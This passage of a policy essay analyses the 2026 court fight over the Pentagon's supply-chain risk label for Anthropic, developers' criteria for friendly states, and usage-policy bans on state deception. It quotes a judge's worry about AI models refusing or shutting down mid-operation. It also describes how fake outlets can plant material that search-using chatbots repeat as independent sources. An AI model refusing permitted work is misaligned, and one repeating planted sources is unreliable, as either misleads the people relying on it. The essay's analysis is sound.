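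The third premise is that the Pentagon can use another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Hegseth himself had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

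Switching was harder in February 2026 than these statements suggest. Claude had been the only leading model cleared for some top secret work, and both Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the transition. Claude was also built into other companies' products, so the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic and still depended on it. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules could not address this. Judge Lin replied that the rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the concern. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, which made the premise that it could switch suppliers much stronger. That premise would fail if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because together they could deny the military a capability that the law allows.

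Most of these objections support an ordinary commercial outcome, in which Anthropic keeps its limits and the Pentagon finds another supplier after some delay. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to change suppliers. The lawsuits arose because the Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a danger to national security and barred other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

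### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Lin's final ruling, on 27 August 2026, set aside the designation under the 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
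| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Also "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Required before the designation | Sufficient afterwards |
| Milder alternatives | The Pentagon showed no sign of considering any | The Pentagon could make "a clean break" |

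#### The meaning of "manipulate"

The statutes explain much of the difference. Congress wrote the 2010 law to protect military systems from counterfeit parts and malicious code, and it applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, which are nearly the opposite of openly stating contract terms and arguing for them. She saw no reason to think that Anthropic would turn to sabotage.

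The 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority did not read "manipulate" as implying ill will. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

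The majority then had to identify something Anthropic does to Claude. The law firm Jones Walker noted that in April the judges had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Judge Lin had focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic cannot change the model, but the majority looked at training, through which Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version. The Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

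This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a refusal denies the customer a function. If honest safety training counts as manipulation, the secretary of defense could probably designate any of them, and the main limit would be the need to show a risk to national security. Katsas considered that risk serious, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

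#### The Pentagon's motive

The courts' disagreement about motive cannot be due to the statutes, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing a company for its opinions under any statute.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had applied for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude, and the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance during that time. Nobody in the government mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Judge Lin also found it significant that Michael thought a deal was close the day after the designation, and that Hegseth had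 considered declaring the company essential to national security.

The last point is weaker than she suggests. The Pentagon could depend on Claude and, for that reason, fear what its supplier might do. Michael's email is harder to explain, because it is odd to be close to a deal with a company one has just called an "unacceptable national security threat".

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. The court's April order had already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

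Timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing the term or for criticising it publicly, because Amodei did both in the same statement. The documents support both readings. In his memo, Michael complains about the press, but he also writes that the risk rose when Anthropic "insisted on terms of service" stricter than the law. A concession by the government's lawyers supports Judge Lin's reading. They told her the department feared tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this to mean that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If she is right, the refusal alone can't have been the reason.

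The courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed the president's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic. Neither makes much sense as a response to one clause in a military contract, and both look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to connect to the Pentagon's needs. This difference does not fully reconcile the rulings, because Judge Lin also found the narrower designation retaliatory, and both courts relied on Michael's memo.

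#### Procedure

The government usually has to warn a company and hear its side before labelling it a security risk, unless the matter is urgent. Judge Lin saw no urgency because the Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions of Claude, and talking to Anthropic would have cleared up the mistaken belief that the company could switch the model off remotely. She also found that Hegseth had broken the department's own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

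The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. It added that any mistake about notice had done no harm, because the department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response and rejected it on 3 June. This review is a weak safeguard for a supplier, because by June the exclusion had been in force for three months, and Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final.

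### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was on the panel that refused in April to suspend the exclusion, but at the May hearing she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she argued that the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. Because the word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not write the law for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

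Her reading makes better sense of the list. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 law refers to "any person", whereas the older one requires an adversary. But that wording concerns who can pose a risk, and US companies can sabotage products just as foreign ones can. It doesn't show that Congress had in mind a supplier openly refusing a use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the record of Congress's debates points to different threats.

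Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. That reading gives the Pentagon a powerful advantage in any negotiation over limits. It probably did not lead the eight companies to accept lawful use in May, since the court had not yet ruled, but they had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

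On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* describes their briefs).

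The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now the exclusion remains in force at the Pentagon, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its commercial dealings with defence contractors.

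## Which states count as friendly

The dispute over Claude was between a US developer and its own government. Developers also have to decide which foreign governments to supply and on what terms, but they rarely define what makes a state an ally. In practice they sort states using five tests, and a state can pass one and fail another.

| Method | Example | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Meta's list of states that may use Llama for defence | Whether the state is on the list |
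| Region of supply | Anthropic's supported regions | Where the customer is |
| Ownership | Anthropic's rule on companies controlled from China | Where the owners are based |
| Contract judged case by case | Anthropic's exceptions for government customers | The developer's view of each customer |
| A word such as "democracies" | OpenAI's national partnerships | How the developer interprets the word |

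### Meta's list of allies

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibit everyone from using the models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". OpenAI deleted a similar ban in January 2024, whereas Meta kept its ban in the text and made exceptions for chosen states.

Meta probably meant the ban to be broad. It appears in a list of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", so one could argue that it doesn't cover harmless military work. But the same entry mentions material under US arms export rules, which can include technical data about military aircraft.

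Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the first exception that November in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. It covered US agencies working on defence and national security, and the companies that support them. His examples ranged from the mundane, such as Oracle using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, to the military, such as Scale AI adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

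Clegg wrote that Meta wanted to support America's "closest allies too", but didn't name them. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were getting similar access. Together with the United States, these countries form the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. In September 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer confirmed the four countries' access in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) and added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

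Meta did not name any of these states in its usage policy. In August 2026 its website still showed the Llama 3 ban without an exception. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells government agencies and their partners to email the company if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and says Meta will consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". It is therefore unclear whether a listed state already has permission or each of its agencies must still ask.

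Meta also doesn't specify in the announcements which bans it lifts. Permission for "national security use cases" must relax the military ban, and presumably the ban on espionage. But the Llama policies separately prohibit writing malicious code, and neither Clegg nor Kaplan mentions that rule. A British intelligence agency that wanted to use Llama to break into a foreign network could not tell from the public documents whether Meta allowed it.

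Meta leaves responsible use to the states themselves and expects them to follow international law and the principles in a US-backed declaration on military AI. It has little choice, because Llama runs on the states' own machines. Kaplan presents this local control as an advantage because governments can retrain Llama on their own secret data and run it on devices in the field.

The list omits Poland, Spain and the Netherlands, though all three belong to both NATO and the EU. A Polish officer who works for NATO could presumably use Llama in that job, while the Polish army would have to ask Meta. The list also omits Ukraine, Taiwan, Israel and all the Gulf states. Kaplan describes the European and Asian additions as "key US democratic allies", but many unlisted states would fit that description. He doesn't explain how Meta chose among them, and says only that it will consider adding more "in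 consultation with the US government".

Companies in some listed states face another obstacle. The Llama 4 policy does not give people who live in the EU, or companies based there, the rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text. A defence contractor in Munich therefore cannot build a product on such a model under the standard licence, even though Germany is on Meta's list. A US contractor may build the same product and sell it in Germany. The German army could buy it and perhaps build its own, since the restriction mentions only individuals and companies.

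The ban does little to stop states that ignore it. Heise's *Meta's Llama is used for military purposes*, drawing on a Reuters report, describes a chatbot that Chinese researchers with close ties to the People's Liberation Army built on Llama 2 to analyse military data and support operational decisions. Heise doubted that the chatbot was very powerful, but the licence plainly prohibited this use. The list matters more to companies such as Lockheed Martin, which can now build military products on Llama without breaching its licence.

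### Regions and owners

Anthropic sells Claude only in regions it supports. Its usage policy also forbids customers from giving anyone else access in violation of that rule, so a reseller in a supported country may not pass Claude on to a buyer in an unsupported one.

Until September 2025, Chinese companies could get around the restriction through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route by excluding organisations controlled from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". For example, a game studio in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company would be barred from using Claude, even if it had no connection to any army. The rule gives majority ownership as one form of control, so a smaller stake might also disqualify a company if it carried enough power over decisions.

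Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their executives want. These companies' subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile military. They could also use its answers to train competing models. The announcement names only China, but The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule applies to other countries the US classifies as adversaries. According to the outlet, no major US AI company had made such a change before.

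Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is good evidence that Anthropic was serious about the rule, although he cited the figure to show the Pentagon how much his company had done for national security.

An ownership rule is more precise than a ban on certain uses because a company can check its shareholders before it signs up. But the rule depends on a list of regions, so any faults in the list affect the rule too. Anthropic says it restricts regions for "legal, regulatory, and security risks". If it left out a friendly country because of a regulatory dispute, the rule would also exclude companies owned from that country, though Anthropic's reasons for the rule would hardly apply to them.

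Meta also limits its hosted models by region. Its terms refer customers to a geographic policy and require them to comply with US, EU, British and UN sanctions, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of two versions from summer 2026. These rules determine who can buy from Anthropic and Meta, but not whether those customers may use the models for military work.

### OpenAI's national partnerships

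In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build data centres and adopt the company's products. OpenAI offered the programme to countries that "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails", as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. OpenAI said it would work "in coordination with the US government".

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI expected to open the first fifth of it in 2026, and the Emirates would in turn invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. The announcement calls the programme "rooted in democratic values". Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* found this language notable, given the history of human rights violations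 in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

"Democratic" here could describe either the partner or the supplier. The Emirates do not qualify as a democratic partner. If the word describes the supplier, it means only that the technology comes from a company in a democracy, which would be true for any customer. OpenAI's wording about countries that would "prefer" democratic AI is closer to the second reading. On that reading, the word is no basis for accepting Abu Dhabi and refusing Beijing. The US government's role is a basis, since OpenAI developed the Emirati agreement in close coordination with it and thanked President Trump for making it possible.

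OpenAI has a reasonable argument for such partnerships. A monarchy that cannot get US models may buy Chinese ones, and its residents benefit from good software as much as anyone else. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the programme as a way for countries to determine their own future in AI when most cannot afford to build a competitor. This is a good case for selling to the Emirates, but it gives little reason to call the arrangement democratic.

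The programme has since grown to include partners with very different governments. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists the first group in its education programme as Estonia, Greece, the Italian university association CRUI, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Estonia is an established democracy, while Jordan is a monarchy whose king holds extensive powers. This difference hardly matters for a programme about schools and universities, but it matters more for some of the other fields OpenAI works in with countries. *How countries can end the capability overhang* announced an expansion in 2026 that included cybersecurity and disaster response.

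A country's partnership with OpenAI doesn't exempt its government from OpenAI's usage policy. For example, access to a data centre doesn't entitle the Emirati police to use ChatGPT to monitor dissidents, and the policy requires OpenAI's approval for law enforcement and national security work. But OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the partners it has approved, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these governments has received approval.

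Meta and OpenAI both describe their foreign partners in terms of democracy, and both involve the US government in choosing them. These standards conflict in the United Arab Emirates, which is a US partner but not a democracy, and OpenAI followed US foreign policy there. An ally that relies on either company should therefore worry more about a dispute with the US government than about becoming less democratic.

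### Limits that protect only Americans

An AI developer can sell to a friendly state without barring other customers from surveilling that state's residents. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy banned "mass surveillance of Americans", and OpenAI's contract prohibits domestic surveillance of "US persons", a legal term that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. Neither phrase protects the general population of an allied country such as France or Japan.

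A US intelligence agency might buy the location records of two million French phones and ask a model to work out who meets whom, even though none of the owners is a suspect. This would not break either company's limits, although the same analysis of American phones would very probably break both. US law also protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans, so "any lawful use" would probably permit the French analysis.

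In his statement, Amodei supports "lawful foreign intelligence" but objects to domestic surveillance. His main argument is that AI can assemble scattered data into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life", which is just as true of someone in France. To justify the distinction, he needs his other argument, that domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. A government that watches its own voters can intimidate the people who should be able to remove it. The US government has much less power over French voters, and France has its own laws and counterintelligence services to protect them.

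This argument justifies treating domestic surveillance as a special danger. It doesn't show that bulk surveillance of an ally's population is harmless, and France may be unable to detect it. The argument also applies to every democracy, so the wording of a ban matters. If Anthropic signed a contract with a British agency, a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" would protect people in Britain from their own government, but a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" would not.

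Close allies could also get around contracts that protect only each country's own residents. Suppose a British and a US agency each use Claude under such a contract. The British agency could analyse Americans' data, the US agency could analyse Britons' data, and they could exchange reports, without either asking the model for anything its own contract prohibits. There is no public evidence that any agency has used an AI model this way, but the Five Eyes already share intelligence, so a careful contract should cover the possibility.

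### Israel

Israel is a good test of what developers mean by a friendly state. It is a close US ally and holds competitive elections, but it is not on Meta's list. People in the countries that supply it also disagree intensely about its treatment of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. The military could therefore get the models without OpenAI having classified Israel as an ally. When a cloud company resells a model, the cloud company's choice of customers can matter more than the developer's.

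In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, and in September withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. This rule concerns an act, and Microsoft applied it to one unit of an allied state. It did not reclassify Israel as unfriendly, and it continued its other work for the country, including cybersecurity. A list of friendly states would have been less precise, because Microsoft could only have kept Israel on it or removed the whole country.

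Microsoft's wording refers to civilians, which also avoids a problem with limits on "domestic" surveillance. Palestinians in the West Bank are civilians, but people could dispute whether monitoring them counts as domestic, because they live under Israeli military control and most are not Israeli citizens.

The case also shows how much a rule about acts depends on someone discovering violations. Microsoft acted after journalists published detailed allegations. It said it reviewed its own business records without reading the ministry's data. The surveillance would probably have gone on longer if Unit 8200 sources had not talked to the press, or if the unit had run a downloaded model on its own computers.

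### The view from France and China

From the French point of view, the friendly government is France's own and the US developers are foreign suppliers. Mistral, the leading French developer, favours its home state and a neighbouring ally, much as the US developers do. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the country's forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral had also agreed in 2025 to develop military AI with Helsing, a German defence company.

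The agreement makes France's access to AI models less dependent on its relations with the United States. Meta added France to its list and consults Washington about further additions, so French planners have to consider what would happen to their access to future models if those relations worsened. Mistral also releases many of its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules on military use, so France's armed forces can use them on the same terms as any other country's.

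French officials could also apply Anthropic's reasoning about ownership to US companies. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from US providers even if they store it abroad. If legal compulsion were enough to exclude a company, a French developer would have grounds to refuse US-owned customers. Anthropic would presumably answer that independent courts supervise such demands in the United States, whereas Chinese companies have little chance of resisting theirs. That difference is real, but relying on it requires a judgment about the two political systems, beyond the fact that a state can compel companies to hand over data.

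DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, once had a stricter published rule than Meta. Its own licence for its early models banned all military use, with no exception for China's army. For its R1 model in January 2025, DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on use. Alibaba, also Chinese, has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

The licences for these downloadable Chinese models apply the same terms to the US and Chinese armies, but that doesn't show that the companies are neutral. A developer with a permissive licence may still help its own government in private, and if Anthropic is right about Chinese law, the state can demand that help. US developers publish more about which states they favour, which makes them easier to criticise.

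### Where a list works and where it fails

A list is clearer than a principle for anyone who needs to know in advance whether their country qualifies. A Japanese contractor can see that Kaplan's announcement includes Japan. If Meta had written only "democracies", a contractor in Hungary or Singapore could not tell whether Meta would accept their country, and OpenAI's use of "democratic" for a programme that began in Abu Dhabi would add to the confusion. A list also makes favouritism visible, because anyone can see that Meta included South Korea and left out Poland, and ask why.

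A list of friendly states is much worse at dealing with change than a rule about conduct. Meta has not published any condition under which it would remove a state from its list. If a listed government started using Llama against its political opponents, it would stay on the list until Meta removed it, and it would keep its copies of the model even after that. Microsoft's rule on the surveillance of civilians applied to Unit 8200 without amendment, although Microsoft enforced it only after a press investigation.

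Meta's list is also dated because it covers only Llama, and the company's newer models belong to a family called Muse. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes the Muse Wonder models as the company's most capable yet at running agents. Neither Clegg's announcement nor Kaplan's covers the Muse family. Customers using Muse models that Meta hosts itself must follow a separate usage policy and the geographic rules.

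In August 2026 Meta also released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, points out that the acceptable use annex attached to earlier Llama licences is gone, and that the model can run on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. Sanctions and export laws may still restrict who can use it, but the licence no longer distinguishes between the French army, which Meta first allowed to use Llama in September 2025, and the Chinese military researchers, whom Meta never gave permission.

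## What the rules say about deception by states

No deception clause at the five largest US developers names a state or exempts a friendly one, so as written the clauses bind the Pentagon as much as the Chinese army. Meta and Anthropic do use lists of countries elsewhere, to decide which governments can have their models and on what terms. A government can, however, negotiate a contract that relaxes the published rules, and the public parts of the Pentagon's contracts do not mention deception.

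### Kinds of state deception

Not all government influence is deceptive. In open persuasion, a government argues its case under its own name, for example when an embassy publishes the trial results of a vaccine. Propaganda is systematic, one-sided messaging for a political purpose. It can be signed or anonymous, and true or false. A state broadcaster that reports every failure of a rival's vaccine and none of its successes is producing propaganda, even if every report is true.

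A covert influence operation is a campaign that hides or misrepresents who is behind it. A government that invents local nurses to complain online about a rival's vaccine is running one, even if every complaint is accurate. It deceives readers about who is talking to them, which matters because they would probably trust a nurse more than a foreign government.

Psychological operations are military campaigns to change how foreign audiences feel and behave. The US military has also called them military information support operations. They can be open, as when an army drops signed leaflets explaining how to surrender, or covert, as when it runs fake social media accounts.

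Armies also deceive each other in battle, and the law of war permits ruses such as decoy tanks, false radio traffic and orders forged in the enemy commander's name. It forbids perfidy, which means persuading an enemy that the law protects someone and then exploiting that trust to attack. Soldiers may not, for example, pretend to surrender and then open fire. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the distinction. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that armies may not kill or wound by perfidy.

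AI developers' public rules mostly don't make this distinction. The law of war permits forging an enemy order as a ruse, but Anthropic's public policy is stricter and bans all users from impersonating real people or entities to mislead an audience about where a message came from. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships are closer to the law. They rule out help with war crimes and gross violations of international humanitarian law, which would include at least the worst perfidy, but do not exclude "offensive and defensive military operations" as a category.

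The law of war permits ruses, but it applies only in armed conflict, so a government can't rely on it to justify deceiving civilians in a country at peace. The legality of such a campaign depends on other laws. A developer may still prohibit it, depending on the deception clauses in its usage policy and the terms of the contract.

### The clauses at five developers

Anthropic's clauses are the most detailed and OpenAI's are among the shortest. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the Google products that refer to it. Meta's rules for Llama 3 and Llama 4 forbid users from intentionally deceiving others, and the Llama 4 policy gives disinformation as an example. xAI's acceptable use policy now carries the name SpaceXSI (2026) and took effect on 14 August.

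| Developer | Central wording | Does it cover invented people? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fake personas or outlets "to mislead people about their origin or attribution" | Yes, explicitly | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction; government contracts |
| OpenAI | No use "to manipulate or deceive people" | Yes, under the general wording | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
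| Google | No "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities" | Probably, as "other deceptive actions" | Education, documentary, science, art, or "substantial benefits to the public" |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No use to "intentionally deceive or mislead others" | Yes, under the general wording | None attached to the clause |
| SpaceXSI | No "creating fake accounts" or misrepresenting identities | Yes, if they have accounts | None for deception |

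The clauses rarely mention governments. OpenAI bans "foreign or domestic election interference", which covers interference by any state in any other state's election. Anthropic forbids users from identifying content to censor "on behalf of a government organization". So Anthropic can write rules specifically about governments when it wants to, but it chose general wording for deception, which covers an ally's intelligence service as well as a private fraudster.

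Google's public-benefit exception is the easiest for a friendly state to use without a special contract. Google may make an exception where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, and it doesn't specify which public. A US official could argue that a deceptive campaign benefits Americans by weakening a rival, even though it deceives people elsewhere. Google would have to approve the exception, and it has not said publicly that it has ever made one for a government.

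SpaceXSI's policy has no specific clause on disinformation. It lists fake accounts among failures to comply with "laws or regulations", so a government customer might argue that the ban doesn't apply if the law permits the accounts. But the policy separately prohibits misrepresenting identities, evidence "or other information", which is broad enough to include most organised lying. It also bans "espionage" with no exception for US intelligence agencies, so those agencies would need different terms.

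Meta's clause no longer applies to everything Meta releases. For example, the open-source licence for its Muse Glimmer model has no rule on deception. Customers using models that Meta hosts must follow a separate acceptable use policy. They must also label AI-generated content "where applicable law requires" it, according to the terms tracked by ConductAtlas. This requirement does little to restrain a government that can exempt its military from such a law.

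OpenAI's rules are stricter about elections than about other subjects. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define political campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to produce such messages, even if a person reviews each one. A government that openly campaigned for a referendum with thousands of generated emails would break this rule. A government that secretly attacked a foreign vaccine would not be campaigning in this sense, so OpenAI would have to rely on its general ban on deceiving people.

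### Anthropic's text on hidden sponsors and fake outlets

Anthropic's November 2026 policy has separate sections on disinformation and "deceptive campaigns". The first mainly covers false or misleading content. The second covers campaigns that hide their origin, and most of its bans apply even if the content is true.

The ban on hidden sponsorship covers content meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". For example, a defence ministry cannot use Claude to write articles about a neighbour's corrupt generals, even accurate ones, if it pays a company to publish them and the company conceals who is paying. It could use Claude for the same articles if it published them under its own name, so the policy allows open persuasion, including much propaganda that states its source.

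A separate clause bans distributing content through networks of "fake or ostensibly independent outlets" to hide a common source. The word "ostensibly" extends the ban to real local news sites that a sponsor has bought or funded. These sites would employ journalists, but readers would still mistakenly believe that several independent newsrooms had reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic also bans planting material for search engines and AI systems to find, if the material misrepresents its origin. Such a campaign may need very few human readers. If twenty sites that pose as unconnected all report that a vaccine is contaminated, a chatbot that searches the web may treat them as twenty independent sources and repeat the claim to someone who has never visited any of them.

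The last two clauses in the section cover suppliers. Users may not build or maintain software for deceptive campaigns, or sell such campaigns as a service. Governments often hire contractors for this work, and without these clauses a contractor could claim that it only wrote the account-management software and that someone else carried out the deception.

The November text also closed a possible loophole for governments. The policy in force in March 2026 banned fake personas that mislead people about the origin of content "without consent or legal right". An official whose government had authorised a covert operation could have argued that the authorisation was a legal right. Anthropic has dropped those words, and the persona clause in its disinformation section now exempts only disclosed parody, satire and fiction. This makes the ban on covert influence clearer for any agency on the ordinary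 terms.

### Whether a contract can lift the ban

Anthropic can relax any of these bans in a government contract. The first exceptions it announced, in June 2024, allowed agencies to study other people's covert influence campaigns but not to run their own.

The later record is less reassuring. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, in talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic agreed to eliminate "most restrictions" but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The court does not mention disinformation in its account of the talks, or influence operations in its examples of what the Pentagon's terms already permitted by January 2026.

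It seems likely that Anthropic was willing to drop the ban on deception. If the ban was still in the Pentagon's terms when the talks began, it was one of the restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed and not one of the two that Anthropic kept. If it had already been removed, Anthropic did not try to restore it. This is an inference from what the court left out. "Most" also does not mean "all but two", and the two sides never signed the terms under discussion.

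Even if the inference is right, it shows only that Anthropic did not consider the ban worth losing the contract over, not that the Pentagon asked for help with a deceptive campaign or that Claude would have provided it.

People outside Anthropic were arguing about this months before the ruling. *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argued that a company with only two red lines has accepted everything else. The author, an EU citizen, feared that the US military might be told to turn European opinion in favour of giving up Greenland, and that Anthropic would now allow its models to be used for this. Neither red line would prevent this, since one protects Americans and the other concerns killing.

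A commenter replied that the complaint was mistaken, because Anthropic's usage policy bans disinformation and refusing to compromise on two uses doesn't mean being "okay" with all the others. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's help page on exceptions, which gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use Anthropic may allow. The page says all other restrictions still apply, including those on disinformation campaigns, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

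The author answered that the passage begins with "For example", so it describes only one kind of agreement, in which Anthropic keeps the ban. It does not commit Anthropic to keeping the ban in agreements with other customers.

The author's reading of the help page is the better one. The sentence that lists disinformation among the uses that remain banned also lists malicious cyber operations, yet the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations two months before the debate. A lawful military hack might not count as "malicious", but it would be harder to argue that a lawful campaign of false stories isn't disinformation, because false stories are disinformation whether or not they are authorized. So either the ban on disinformation was firmer than the ban on hacking, or the sentence did not describe the Pentagon's terms. The court's later finding about "most restrictions" makes the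 second explanation more likely.

The commenter is right, however, that giving up a contractual ban is different from supporting what it prohibited. The post's title assumes a willingness that nobody has documented. The post also quotes Claude's suggestion that Anthropic had drawn its red lines around "the optics of harm". That is very weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since chatbots often adopt the assumptions in a question and Claude did not take part in the decision.

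OpenAI can make similar exceptions. Partners that receive one under its November 2026 policy must still follow its national security principles. These forbid evading the law or oversight but do not discuss influence operations or the deception of foreign audiences. The principles also forbid using AI to "fabricate, manipulate, or falsely substantiate evidence", but only in a passage about domestic use.

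Friendly states are also the most likely to get an exception. OpenAI's principles give the United States "a distinctive role", and the company expects to work with US allies. But an alliance is "not enough on its own", and OpenAI also considers a partner's respect for human rights and the risks of the proposed use. A reviewer could reasonably reject a deceptive health campaign on those grounds, or because the principles support uses that "benefit people". That would be a matter of judgment, whereas such a campaign is banned for customers without an exception.

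### US law on military influence

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the main question is whether US law forbids the campaign. As with surveillance, the law protects Americans much better than anyone else. 10 U.S.C. § 2241a bars the Pentagon from spending money on publicity or propaganda inside the United States unless another law specifically authorises it. No equivalent statute generally prohibits the military from misleading foreign civilians.

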